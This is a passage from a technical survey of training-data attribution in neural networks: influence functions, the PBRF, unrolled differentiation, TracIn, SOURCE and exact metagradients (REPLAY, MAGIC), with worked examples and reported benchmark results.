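The first three parts of the mismatch come from what the damped formula approximates, not from calculation errors. Applied to a partly trained network, the formula approximates a quantity that Bae and colleagues named the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), rather than the result of retraining. The PBRF gives the parameters that would result from pushing the model to do worse on one training example while keeping its parameters and its other predictions close to what they were.

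Let θˢ be the trained parameters, yⱼ(θ) the network's output on example j, and Lⱼ(y) the loss when that output is y. To remove some of the weight of example i, the PBRF finds the θ that minimises

(1/n) · Σⱼ Dⱼ(yⱼ(θ), yⱼ(θˢ)) − ε · ℓᵢ(θ) + (λ/2) · ‖θ − θˢ‖²

The middle term rewards a higher loss on example i, and ε = 1/n corresponds to full removal. The last term is the damping penalty. The first term penalises changes to the outputs on the training data, using the Bregman divergence

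Dⱼ(y, yˢ) = Lⱼ(y) − Lⱼ(yˢ) − ∇Lⱼ(yˢ) · (y − yˢ)

where yˢ is the old output. The divergence measures how far the loss at the new output lies above the straight line that touches the loss curve at the old one. It is never negative if the loss is convex in the output, as the usual losses are, and it is zero when the output stays the same. With squared error it reduces to (y − yˢ)². The correct answer for the example cancels out, so only the model's own earlier prediction matters. When ε is zero, the trained parameters already minimise the whole expression, however early training stopped.

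In the four-number model, suppose training on 2, 4, 6 and 12 stops with θ at 5, before it reaches the minimum at 6. If training resumes without the 12, θ falls to 4, an apparent effect of −1. But resuming with all four numbers would have raised θ to 6, so the deletion's real effect at convergence is −2. The PBRF excludes the extra training. Without damping, it minimises (θ − 5)² − ¼(θ − 12)², which puts θ at 2.67, a change of −2.33. The influence formula again underestimates the change, at −1.75, because it ignores the curvature lost by removing the 12.

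Bae and colleagues compared the formula's predicted changes in test loss with three kinds of measured change, using five networks trained on a tenth of MNIST.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
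| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The figures are rank correlations. Each is imprecise because there were so few deletions, but the formula's predictions did not correlate usefully with retraining from scratch for any of the five networks. The deletions were random, so the formula lacked the advantage it had in the earlier tests, which used the most influential images.

Another experiment continued training twice, once with the deleted example and once without it, and took the difference between the two models. This cancels the effect of the extra training without using the PBRF. Across four datasets, the ordinary correlation with the formula's predictions rose from 0.05–0.44 to 0.52–0.92. Much of the apparent failure in tests that start from a trained network may therefore come from the extra training.

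The damped formula with the Gauss–Newton matrix is a first-order approximation to the PBRF, so close agreement between them isn't very surprising. The agreement shows that the approximation and the solver work, but not that the PBRF is what a user wants to know. Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is enough for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples, which don't require exact retraining effects. But finding out whether a model would have learned a fact without a certain document requires the effect of retraining, and the PBRF starts from a model that has already learned the fact.

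The PBRF has since become a common way to justify influence functions for large models. Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates for language models against this local adjustment. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the original formula performs poorly in practice, then introduces the PBRF as a way to avoid that formula's unrealistic assumptions.

### Data order, optimisers and training stages

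The classical formula uses only the final parameters, so it gives the same score to two examples with the same final gradient, even if one appeared in the first batch and the other in the last. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) proved in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* that the formula doesn't strictly require a convex loss. If training has reached a point where the gradient is zero and the Hessian is invertible, a small change in the data weights produces another such point nearby, and the formula correctly gives the direction to it. But a new training run isn't guaranteed to end there.

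Damping may not remove the Hessian's negative curvature. In one image classifier, the most negative curvature was about −5, while a reasonable damping value was around 0.0001, far too small to make every curvature positive. The Gauss–Newton matrix avoids this problem.

A more serious difficulty is that slightly reweighting the training examples can make a training run diverge from the original. Schioppa and colleagues derived an upper bound on the distance between the two runs that grows exponentially with the sum of the step sizes. They then continued training two partly trained models, the language model BERT and an image classifier, with extra weight on 16 examples. The distance between the original and reweighted runs grew roughly exponentially, even though the order of the data and all other random choices were the same.

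To see how this affected predictions, they slightly reduced the weight of each of 32 training examples in turn and tracked the loss on 16 test examples. For BERT, the influence scores predicted the changes well for the first few steps, but the correlation soon fell to around zero. For the image classifier, the correlation started lower and also declined. They concluded that influence functions can predict the effect of a short period of fine-tuning, but not of retraining from scratch.

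The decline has two possible explanations, which the experiment doesn't separate. Over a long run, the response to changing a training example's weight may become too nonlinear for any first-order prediction, even one based on the exact derivative. Alternatively, the response may stay nearly linear while the scores give the wrong slope, because Schioppa and colleagues calculated them at the starting checkpoint, without any information about the later steps. A better estimate of the derivative could help only in the second case.

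When training stops early, the error in influence estimates varies across directions in parameter space. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling* that training progresses quickly in directions where the loss curves steeply and slowly where it is nearly flat. In a direction with curvature 0.001, a thousand gradient steps of size 0.1 cover only about 10% of the distance to the minimum. The undamped formula assumes that training covers the full distance, so it overestimates influence in that direction about tenfold. Damping reduces such errors, but a single value of λ can't match training's progress in every direction.

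The classical formula also leaves out the effects of the optimiser. Most language models train with AdamW, which uses past gradients as well as the current one and scales each parameter's step separately. The same example can therefore move the parameters by different amounts at different times. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found that treating AdamW as plain gradient descent was a major source of error even in methods that follow the whole training run.

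Developers also train models in stages, often pretraining on general text and then fine-tuning on examples of the desired behaviour. The formula starts from a zero gradient for one loss over one dataset. Even if fine-tuning reaches a minimum of its loss, that loss has no term for a pretraining document. Putting the document's gradient into the formula anyway would estimate the effect of adding the document to the fine-tuning data, which may be quite different from its effect during pretraining.

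### Tests on language models

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested whether influence scores could find training examples of a known kind. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral by adjusting only a small set of added parameters. In one task, the fine-tuning data mixed 20 harmful requests and answers with harmless ones. When the fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer, a method for tracing it to the training data succeeded if it ranked a harmful training example first.

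With equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, the three gradient-based methods succeeded 82% to 95% of the time. When only 8% of the data was harmful, their success rate was at most 7% on Llama 2 and 21% on Mistral. A simpler method, which compares the models' internal representations of the two texts, succeeded at least 96% of the time on both models. It was also better at finding training sentences with the same emotion or grammatical task as a test sentence, and examples with the same hidden trigger phrase. All the methods did well on simple arithmetic problems.

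These tasks don't measure agreement with retraining. Li and colleagues assumed that the most influential examples are in the same category as the query, which favours methods that look for similar examples. They did fine-tune new models on the examples each method selected, and on two of the three datasets the influence-selected examples produced worse models. But this tests whether the selected examples make a good training set on their own, not whether the method predicts what would happen if they were removed.

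They offered three explanations for the poor scores. One was that damping can overwhelm a Hessian with few strongly curved directions, leaving the damped inverse close to a multiple of the identity matrix. The score then reduces to a dot product of gradients. Their Mistral results fit this explanation, since LiSSA's success rate was within 0.1 percentage points of a plain dot product's in every setting they tabulated. They also blamed uncertain convergence, which made the scores unstable during fine-tuning.

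Their third explanation, which they considered the most fundamental, is that parameter changes don't correspond to changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless data and on harmful data moved the parameters about equally far, but only the harmful data made the model comply with most harmful requests. This is weak evidence against influence functions, because they use the direction of a parameter change as well as its size, and so can predict very different effects on the same query from two changes of equal size.

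Luo and colleagues ran a more direct test by retraining their four language models. For each model, they used EK-FAC scores to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning data that should make the model more or less likely to decline unanswerable questions. They then deleted these examples or doubled their weight and retrained with the data in the same order. The changes had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to those predicted, and didn't reliably work better than the same changes to random examples. When they tried other weights, the size of the effect didn't vary steadily with the size of the change.

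Part of this failure may come from the choice of query. The scores estimated changes in the average log-probability of a set of target answers, but the main test counted how often the model declined to answer, and that log-probability can change without changing how often the model declines. The selected examples were still relevant, because rewriting their responses changed the behaviour much more than rewriting those of random examples. Deletion also sometimes works in language models, as Dai and colleagues' grammar experiment showed.

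## Estimating influence by following the training run

The classical formula works backwards from the finished model, and much of its error in neural networks comes from assuming that training ended at a unique minimum. Unrolling instead starts at the step where an example entered training and follows its effect through the later updates. It doesn't require training to converge, but it needs some record of the run. *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019) derives the formula for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the plain update rule.

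### The unrolled formula

Suppose two training runs start from the same parameters and use the same batches in the same order, except that the second run leaves out example i. If the example appears once, at step s, the runs are identical until then. At step s the first run subtracts ηₛ∇ℓᵢ(θₛ) from the parameters and the second doesn't, which opens a gap between them:

dₛ₊₁ = ηₛ ∇ℓᵢ(θₛ)

From then on both runs use the same examples, but they compute the gradients at slightly different parameters. If Hₜ is the Hessian of the loss on batch t, the two gradients differ by about Hₜdₜ. One more update therefore changes the gap to

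dₜ₊₁ ≈ dₜ − ηₜHₜdₜ = (I − ηₜHₜ) dₜ

Repeating this up to the last step and taking the dot product with the query's gradient gives the predicted effect of removing the example:

∇φ(θ_T)ᵀ · [product of (I − ηₜHₜ) over every step t after s] · ηₛ∇ℓᵢ(θₛ)

Here θ_T is the final parameters, and the factors are ordered from the last step on the left to step s + 1 on the right. An example that appears in several epochs contributes one such term each time it appears.

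If the optimiser is plain SGD and the Hessians are exact, this expression is the negative of the metagradient for example i. The remaining approximation is using a derivative to predict the effect of deleting the example entirely.

The one-parameter model from earlier shows how the formula works. Suppose θ starts at 0 and training visits 2, 4, 6 and 12 once each, with a step size of 0.1. The gradient is 2(θ − x), so each step moves θ a fifth of the way towards the current number x. The curvature is always 2, so every later factor is 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8. If the 12 comes last, it raises θ from 2.10 to 4.08, so removing it lowers the final θ by 1.98. If the 12 comes first, it raises θ by 2.4, but the next three steps multiply that increase by 0.8³, or 0.512. Removing the 12 then lowers the final θ by only 1.23.

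The formula gives both answers exactly because the curvature is constant and the 12 appears only once. If training goes through the data twice with the 12 first each time, the formula predicts a change of −1.39, but the true change is −1.52. The prediction is off because the factor for the second visit includes the 12's own curvature, which deleting the 12 would remove. The classical formula has the same kind of error.

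In a network with many parameters, the later factors change the gap by different amounts in different directions. With a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies the gap by 0.8 in a direction with curvature 2, so only about 1% of it remains after 20 steps. In a direction with curvature 0.001, about 90% remains after a thousand steps. Where the curvature is negative, the gap grows, by 10% per step if the curvature is −1. This growth could explain the rapid divergence that Schioppa and colleagues saw between reweighted training runs.

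### Retracing the run

Multiplying these matrices together would be impractical, so Hara and colleagues worked backwards from the end of training. They first set u to the query's gradient. At each step, they took the dot product of u with the gradient of every example in the batch, scaled it by the step size, and then replaced u with u − ηHu. One backward pass scores every training example for one query, using only Hessian–vector products.

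The method requires a lot of storage because it needs the parameters from every step. Storing 100,000 steps for a model with a billion two-byte parameters would take 200 terabytes. As far as Bae and colleagues knew in 2024, the largest model anyone had applied exact unrolling to had about 300,000 parameters.

Hara and colleagues tested the scores on training sets of 200 examples, small enough that they could retrain the model without each example in turn. They used census records (Adult), newsgroup posts and handwritten digits, and the query was the average loss on 200 other examples. The table gives Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on how many pairs of examples are in the right order. A tau of 0.45 means about 72% of pairs are ordered correctly.

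| Data | Logistic regression, unrolled | Logistic regression, classical | Neural network, unrolled | Neural network, classical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Newsgroups | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Digits | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

Unrolling did better in every case, though only slightly on the newsgroup network. Each network had only two layers of eight units, and the target was easier to predict than the actual change in loss. Hara and colleagues computed the target by multiplying the true change in the parameters by the gradient of the loss, which leaves out any error from the loss's curvature.

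For non-convex losses, their bound on the error grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps, so it guarantees little about long runs.

To use the method on larger image classifiers, they retraced only the last of 20 epochs. Removing the harmful examples identified with this shortcut improved accuracy about as much as removing those identified with the full method. But in the main experiment, they removed the examples only for the last of the 20 retraining epochs, so the test couldn't measure what the shortcut missed about earlier training.

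### TracIn

TracIn avoids both the Hessians and the step-by-step record. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. In its ideal form, an example's score is the total fall in the query's loss over the steps that used that example. For small steps, each fall is approximately the step size times the dot product of the query's gradient and the example's gradient. Developers usually save the parameters only occasionally, as checkpoints, so the practical version adds up these products over the checkpoints:

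score = Σ_c η_c ∇φ(θ_c) · ∇ℓᵢ(θ_c)

A positive score means the example helped lower the loss. The formula has no factors for later steps, and it takes the query's gradient during training instead of at the end. It therefore measures an example's immediate effect, even if later training erased that effect.

In the four-number model, with the value of θ as the query, TracIn's ideal score for the 12 is an increase of 2.4 if it comes first and 1.98 if it comes last. Deleting the 12 has a smaller effect if it comes first, lowering the final θ by 1.23 rather than 1.98. TracIn's figures correctly describe how θ moved during training, but they would mislead someone deciding what to delete.

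Garima and colleagues wanted to explain how the loss changes over training, not to predict the effect of deleting examples. Their ideal scores for all the examples add up to the query's total fall in loss, but deletion effects generally don't. They argue that deletion is a poor measure when the data contain copies, because removing one copy may change nothing. That objection is reasonable when dividing up credit, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know what removing one copy would do.

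The ideal score also requires training on one example at a time, which the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic. Within a batch, there is no obvious way to divide the fall in loss among the examples. The gradient version divides it according to their dot products, and Garima and colleagues found that its predictions for whole batches had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes in loss at each step.

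The main evaluation of TracIn was a search for wrong labels. The researchers changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and ranked the images by each image's influence on its own loss. More than 80% of the wrong labels appeared in the first fifth of TracIn's ranking, compared with less than half for influence functions. Both methods used only the network's last layer. This shows that TracIn can find examples that conflict with the rest of the data, but mislabelled examples also tend to have large gradients, so a method could do well on this test without predicting the effects of deleting examples.

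The choice of checkpoints affects the scores. On handwritten digits, one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the final checkpoint did, because gradients are small once the loss has levelled off.

### SOURCE

Bae and colleagues designed SOURCE in 2024 to keep the later-step factors without storing every step. It divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient, average Hessian and step size as constant within each one. It also treats the gradients and Hessians at different steps as statistically independent. These assumptions give the long product of later-step factors a simple form.

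Consider a segment with K steps of size η, and a direction in which the average curvature is c. A gap that already exists when the segment begins shrinks by a factor of e^(−ηKc) before it ends. The example's own appearances in the segment also create a new gap, which is proportional to its average gradient times

(1 − e^(−ηKc)) / c

This multiplier is close to 1/c in steep directions, as in the classical formula, but levels off at ηK in flat ones, which avoids the undamped formula's overestimate. The table compares the multipliers for 1,000 steps of size 0.1.

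| Curvature | Classical, undamped | SOURCE, one segment | Classical, damping of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 63 | 50 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 95 | 91 |

The last two columns are similar because the damping equals 1/(ηK). With one segment, SOURCE is therefore close to a damped influence function that uses averages over the run instead of the final gradient and Hessian. The damping value can also be interpreted in terms of how long the model trained. With more segments, SOURCE accounts for changes in curvature during training and gets closer to full unrolling.

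SOURCE doesn't account for where in a segment an example appeared. It estimates the average effect over different batch orders, so it can't explain effects specific to one order. It also uses the EK-FAC approximation for the Hessian, so errors in that approximation carry over into its estimates. With six checkpoints, SOURCE takes about six times as much computation as an EK-FAC influence function.

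In the longer version of the paper, *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), Bae, Lin and colleagues give LDS results for FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images. They retrained networks on 100 random halves of the data, several times per half. The second column shows the results when scores from ten trained models are combined.

| Method | LDS, one model | LDS, ten models |
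|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Hydra | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE, averaged parameters | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

Hydra, a method from 2021, uses the training gradient from every step and the query's gradient at the end of training, but sets all the later Hessians to zero. It needs far more storage than TracIn and still scored lower. Both scored below the EK-FAC influence function, which includes curvature but uses only the final model. On this task at least, the final model's curvature was more useful than a record of the training path without curvature. Averaging over ten models barely helped Hydra or TracIn, which suggests that chance differences between runs weren't their main problem.

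The version with averaged parameters calculates the gradients and Hessian once per segment, at the average of that segment's checkpoints. With three segments, it takes half the computation of the full version, and its LDS is only 0.04 lower for one model.

Bae and colleagues also tested regression, text classification and language modelling, using networks of up to 120 million parameters. SOURCE had the highest LDS on every task except CIFAR-10. Its advantage was clearer in networks trained for only three epochs on partly corrupted data, where TracIn also beat influence functions. Even with linear models, there was a gap between SOURCE and influence functions after three epochs, but it narrowed with further training. All methods did much worse at predicting the average effect of removing a single example.

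### Keeping the order of the data

SOURCE gives the same score to two copies of a document in the same segment of the training run. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) keeps each example's exact position in the run, to predict what would happen if one example were missing from one particular step, with the starting parameters and all the other data unchanged.

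The method calculates everything in the unrolled formula except the query's gradient. This produces a vector, called a data value embedding, for each use of an example. The dot product of this vector with a new query's gradient is the predicted effect on that query, so there is no need to retrace training for each query.

To calculate the embeddings, they approximate each batch's Hessian by multiplying every example's gradient by itself and adding up the resulting matrices. If gᵢ is the gradient of example i when training used it, the embedding is

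eᵢ = ηₛ [gᵢ − Σⱼ (gⱼ · gᵢ) eⱼ]

where the sum covers every example j used in a later step. The calculation starts at the last step, where there is nothing to subtract, and works backwards. A later example reduces the influence of an earlier one to the extent that their gradients are similar. An early document about quantum computing, for instance, matters less to the final model if many similar documents follow it.

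Wang and colleagues save the gradients during training instead of recomputing them afterwards. For a 410-million-parameter language model, they compressed the gradients by random projection to 1,024 numbers per layer and treated the layers as independent. The stored vectors took up 171 gigabytes. Producing these vectors after training was about 16 times as fast as the equivalent step in an efficient implementation of influence functions, which has to recompute every training gradient on the final model.

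They checked the predictions by retraining small networks on a tenth of MNIST, with the batch order fixed. For a convolutional network trained for ten epochs, they removed 100 randomly chosen examples one at a time. The rank correlation between predicted and true effects was 0.82 when they removed an example only from the last epoch and 0.68 when they removed it from all ten. In a similar test on a fully connected network, predictions from influence functions had almost no correlation with the true effects.

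Removal from the last epoch is the easier case because errors could accumulate over only a few later steps. The retraining tests also used full gradients and plain SGD. The language-model experiments used compressed gradients and the AdamW optimiser, but calculated scores with the formula for SGD, so the retraining results don't establish how accurate those scores were. Deng and colleagues later derived a correction for AdamW.

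### When an example appears, and in which stage

Wang and colleagues also show what has to be left out of the unrolled formula to arrive at the classical one. They assume that the parameters at every step are close to the final ones, that the Hessian and step size are constant, and that the example is equally likely to appear at any step. Averaging over its possible positions then produces the series

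I + (I − ηH) + (I − ηH)² + …

which approaches (ηH)⁻¹ as the number of steps grows. The inverse Hessian in the classical formula is thus the combined result of all the possible waiting times between an example's use and the end of training. The sum contains no information about which of those times actually occurred.

In a real run, an example's influence can depend heavily on when the model trains on it. Wang and colleagues calculated the average influence of each batch on the final 410-million-parameter model, after adjusting for the step size. Influence was very high for about the first 2,000 steps, then stayed low for a long period before gradually rising until the end. The earliest examples had such large gradients that much of their effect survived. The effects of examples in the middle faded as training continued, while those of later examples had less time to fade.

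An experiment that didn't rely on the embeddings fits this pattern. Wang and colleagues chose training batches whose gradients resembled those of validation text. Doing this only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 kept 96% of the improvement they got from doing it throughout training. But the late rise in influence disappeared when they continued training an already pretrained model on the same general text collection.

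Lee, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, predicted that an example's influence could also change sign or peak sharply as a network moves from one stage of learning to the next. They confirmed this in a toy model.

The unrolled formula also applies unchanged to training in separate stages. A pretraining document changes the parameters during pretraining, and each fine-tuning step then multiplies that change by its own factor, using the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss, which doesn't need to include the document. If the four-number model then trained for ten steps on some other number, the effect of removing the 12 from the end of the first stage would shrink from −1.98 to −0.21. In a direction with curvature 0.001, the same ten steps would remove only 0.1% of the effect.

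SOURCE represents training in stages with one segment for each stage. Bae and colleagues tested it on networks that trained first on digits rotated by four angles and then on digits at a fifth. They asked how removing examples from the first stage would affect predictions on the fifth angle, and ran a similar test on pictures in different artistic styles. Influence functions cannot separate the stages, so Bae and colleagues applied them to the two datasets combined. SOURCE predicted the effects of retraining better than influence functions did in both tests. However, these were small image classifiers, and the second stage used the same kind of task as the first, whereas fine-tuning a language model usually changes the task as well as the data.

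## Computing the exact derivative through a training run

Exact unrolling requires so much storage that it had been limited to small networks or short stretches of training. Researchers trying to use gradients to tune learning rates and other training settings had run into the same problem by 2015.

### Early attempts to differentiate through training

Developers usually choose a learning rate by training with several values and comparing the results, which becomes impractical when there are more than a handful of settings to tune. *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning* (Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams, 2015) instead calculates the derivative of the final loss on held-out examples with respect to every setting at once, by applying the chain rule backwards through the whole training run.

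To avoid storing every version of the parameters, they ran training in reverse. SGD with momentum keeps a velocity v as well as the parameters, and each step makes two updates:

v ← γv − (1 − γ)g

θ ← θ + ηv

Here g is the gradient and γ, a number below 1, is the fraction of the old velocity kept at each step. From the latest θ and v, one can subtract ηv to recover the previous parameters, compute the gradient there, and solve the first equation for the previous velocity. In exact arithmetic, repeating this recovers the whole run from the final state. On a computer it fails, because each multiplication by γ rounds away some digits and each division by γ on the way back magnifies the error. With γ at 0.9, going back a hundred steps magnifies it about 38,000 times. Maclaurin and colleagues therefore stored the lost digits, which take a fraction of a bit per number at each step. With γ at 0.9,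 this used about one two-hundredth of the memory needed to store every state.

"Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning" used the exact derivative to tune 800 separate learning rates for a run of 100 steps. It also treated the training data as a setting to tune, optimising the pixels of ten initially blank images so that a model trained on them would classify handwritten digits well.

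*Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2017) dropped the requirement that training be reversible and compared two ways of applying the chain rule. Forward mode tracks how the current state depends on each setting during training. It needs no record of earlier steps, but its running time grows in proportion to the number of settings, which is acceptable for a learning rate and a momentum term but not for 50,000 data weights. Reverse mode works backward from the end of training and computes all the derivatives in one pass, but it needs the state from every training step.

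Franceschi and colleagues used reverse mode in an early experiment with data weights. They gave half of 5,000 digit images wrong labels, assigned each image a weight between 0 and 1, and adjusted the weights to lower the loss on 5,000 correctly labelled images. The procedure could identify the mislabelled images. However, the model was a linear classifier, and storing every state of a large network's training run remained impractical. According to the *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022), most methods that learned by differentiating through an optimisation process covered only tens of steps, although solving the same problems from scratch could take 100,000 steps or more.

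### REPLAY

Engstrom and colleagues published a reverse-mode algorithm called REPLAY in March 2025. Like Franceschi and colleagues, they describe training as a sequence of states. The state sₜ contains everything the optimiser carries from one step to the next, including the parameters and any running averages. With hₜ for the update at step t,

sₜ₊₁ = hₜ(sₜ, w)

Let Δₜ be the derivative of the query with respect to sₜ. It measures how much the query's final value would change if someone altered the state slightly at step t and then let training continue. At the end of training, Δ_T is simply the query's own gradient. The chain rule gives each earlier one:

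Δₜ = (∂hₜ/∂sₜ)ᵀ Δₜ₊₁

The metaparameters can affect the query through any of the steps. Step t contributes

cₜ = (∂hₜ/∂w)ᵀ Δₜ₊₁

and the metagradient is the sum of these contributions over the whole run.

Automatic differentiation applies the chain rule to each operation in a program. Differentiating an entire training run at once this way would require storing intermediate results from every operation, which Engstrom and colleagues estimate would take terabytes even for a small digit classifier. Differentiating one step at a time requires only the training state from every step, in reverse order.

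REPLAY recalculates most of the states when it needs them. If the order of the data and every random choice are fixed, training again from a saved state produces the same later states. Saving every second state, for example, would halve the storage but add T/2 steps. REPLAY reduces storage much further by nesting the reruns. It divides the run into k segments, divides each of those into k smaller ones, and so on. For a run of 4,096 steps with k = 16, the procedure is as follows.

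1. Go through the run, saving the state at the start of each of 16 segments of 256 steps.
2. Rerun the last segment from its saved state, saving the start of each of its 16 pieces.
3. Rerun the last piece, which is 16 steps long, and keep all its states.
4. Work backwards through those 16 steps, then delete their states.
5. Do the same with the piece before. When a segment is finished, move to the previous segment.

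Engstrom and colleagues put the total at 1 + log_k T training runs and on the order of k·log_k T stored states. Since 16³ is 4,096, this example takes about 4 runs and 48 states. Saving the first 16 states during the original training run would eliminate one of the four runs. The count excludes the backward calculation, which for each step takes a small constant multiple of that step's time.

An optimiser that keeps two running averages stores three numbers per parameter, so at four bytes each, one state of a model with a billion parameters takes 12 gigabytes. Storing all 4,096 states would take 49 terabytes, while 48 states take under 0.6. The choice of k determines the balance between computation and storage:

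| k | Training runs | Stored states |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 24 |
| 16 | 4 | 48 |
| 64 | 3 | 128 |
| 4,096 | 2 | 4,096 |

Maclaurin and colleagues considered saving the parameters at a fraction of the steps and recomputing the rest, but decided this would still take too much memory for large networks. With nested reruns, storage grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. A million steps with k = 16 would need about 80 stored states and six training runs. The technique, called rematerialisation, is well established in computing, but Engstrom and colleagues believe they were the first to use this form of it for metagradients. They preferred it to reversing the optimiser because plain SGD isn't reversible and reversal causes numerical precision problems.

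REPLAY calculates exact derivatives, apart from rounding, for models with billions of parameters and runs of thousands of steps. But only someone who can repeat the run can use it. A developer who has kept the finished model and the training data, but not the order of the batches, cannot reconstruct the intermediate states.

The method soon spread from image and language models to robotics, where *GUILD* (2026) uses it to estimate how each recorded demonstration affects the performance of the policy trained on it. For larger models, even a few extra training runs may take too much compute, so *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) differentiates through segments of training instead of the whole run. The resulting derivative leaves out how an example's effect changes after its segment ends.

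### MAGIC

In April 2025, Ilyas and Engstrom applied REPLAY to data weights and named the resulting attribution method MAGIC. Data weights enter each update only through the batch gradient, Σ wᵢ∇ℓᵢ(θₜ), where the sum covers the examples in batch t. For one query, MAGIC works like this:

1. Train with every weight at 1, and set Δ_T to the gradient of the query at the final state.
2. Use REPLAY to retrieve the state before the last update, along with its batch.
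3. Take the dot product of the updated state hₜ(sₜ, w) with Δₜ₊₁, treating Δₜ₊₁ as a fixed vector. The result is a single number.
4. Differentiate that number with respect to w, which gives cₜ, and with respect to sₜ, which gives Δₜ.
5. Move back one step and repeat until the start of training, adding up the cₜ.

The dot product in step 3 avoids writing down the enormous matrices of derivatives in the chain rule. Only examples in the current batch get a non-zero entry in cₜ. With plain SGD, this is the calculation Hara and colleagues made in 2019, with the sign reversed. MAGIC needs much less storage than their method and also works with other optimisers.

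The most important of these for language models is Adam, on which AdamW is based. In the form that Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, the optimiser keeps two running averages for each parameter, m for the gradient and v for its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← θ − η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero. The corrected values are m̂ = m/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v/(1 − β₂ᵗ), where t counts the updates from 1. The small number ε prevents division by zero. Because the state is now (θ, m, v), Δₜ has three parts. A training example can affect later steps through the averages as well as the parameters, and the backward pass follows all of these paths. Treating Adam as plain gradient descent misses the paths through m and v.

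MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for each query. Ilyas and Engstrom report that each metagradient takes three to five times as much computation as training, so attributing many behaviours this way takes far more computation than training the model.

### A three-step example

Suppose a model has one parameter θ, which starts at 0, and two training examples with losses ½θ² and ½(θ − 2)². The first example pulls θ towards 0 and the second pulls it towards 2. Both are in every batch, the optimiser is plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.25, and the query is the final value of θ. Each update is

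θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − 0.25 · [w₁θₜ + w₂(θₜ − 2)]

With both weights at 1, θ is 0.5 after the first step, 0.75 after the second and 0.875 after the third. More training would bring it closer to 1, where the two pulls balance.

The backward pass starts with Δ₃ = 1, because the query is θ itself. The total curvature is 2, so each step multiplies any change in θ by 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, and Δ halves with each step back. The direct effect of w₂ on an update is 0.25(2 − θₜ).

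| Update | θ before update | Direct effect of w₂ | Multiplier from later steps | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 0.75 | 0.3125 | 1 | 0.3125 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.1875 |
| First | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The metagradient for the second example is the total, 0.625. The example had its largest immediate effect in the first update, but the two later updates reduced that effect to a quarter of its original size. The same pass gives −0.25 for the first example.

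Retraining with different values of w₂ shows how well this derivative predicts the final θ. The classical formula uses only the final model, where θ = 0.875. There, the second example's gradient is −1.125 and the curvature is 2, so the formula gives a derivative of 0.5625.

| Weight of second example | Actual change in θ | Metagradient prediction | Classical prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.0647 | −0.0625 | −0.0563 |
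| 0.5 | −0.3711 | −0.3125 | −0.2813 |
| 0 | −0.8750 | −0.6250 | −0.5625 |

When the weight falls by a tenth, the metagradient's error is about 3% and the classical formula's is 13%. The classical formula is less accurate because it assumes that training reached the minimum, but training stopped before that point. Removing the second example altogether leaves θ at 0, and the metagradient predicts only 71% of the change. The derivative is exact, so this error comes entirely from the straight-line prediction.

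With long enough training, both derivatives approach 0.5, the correct value at the minimum. The metagradient is 0.5 after one step, rises to 0.625 after two and three, and falls to 0.594 after four, even though θ gets closer to its own limit at every step. *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (2026) examines this effect, in which the derivative's error grows before it shrinks. The effect is a problem for anyone using a short run to estimate the derivative at the minimum. In single-run attribution, however, 0.625 is the right answer, because the model being studied stopped training after three steps.

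### When an exact derivative is useless

In the three-step example, the query changes gradually as the weights change, but in ordinary neural-network training it often changes much less gradually. Engstrom and colleagues found that applying REPLAY to a standard training routine often gave metagradients that were infinite and generally unhelpful for improving the metaparameters.

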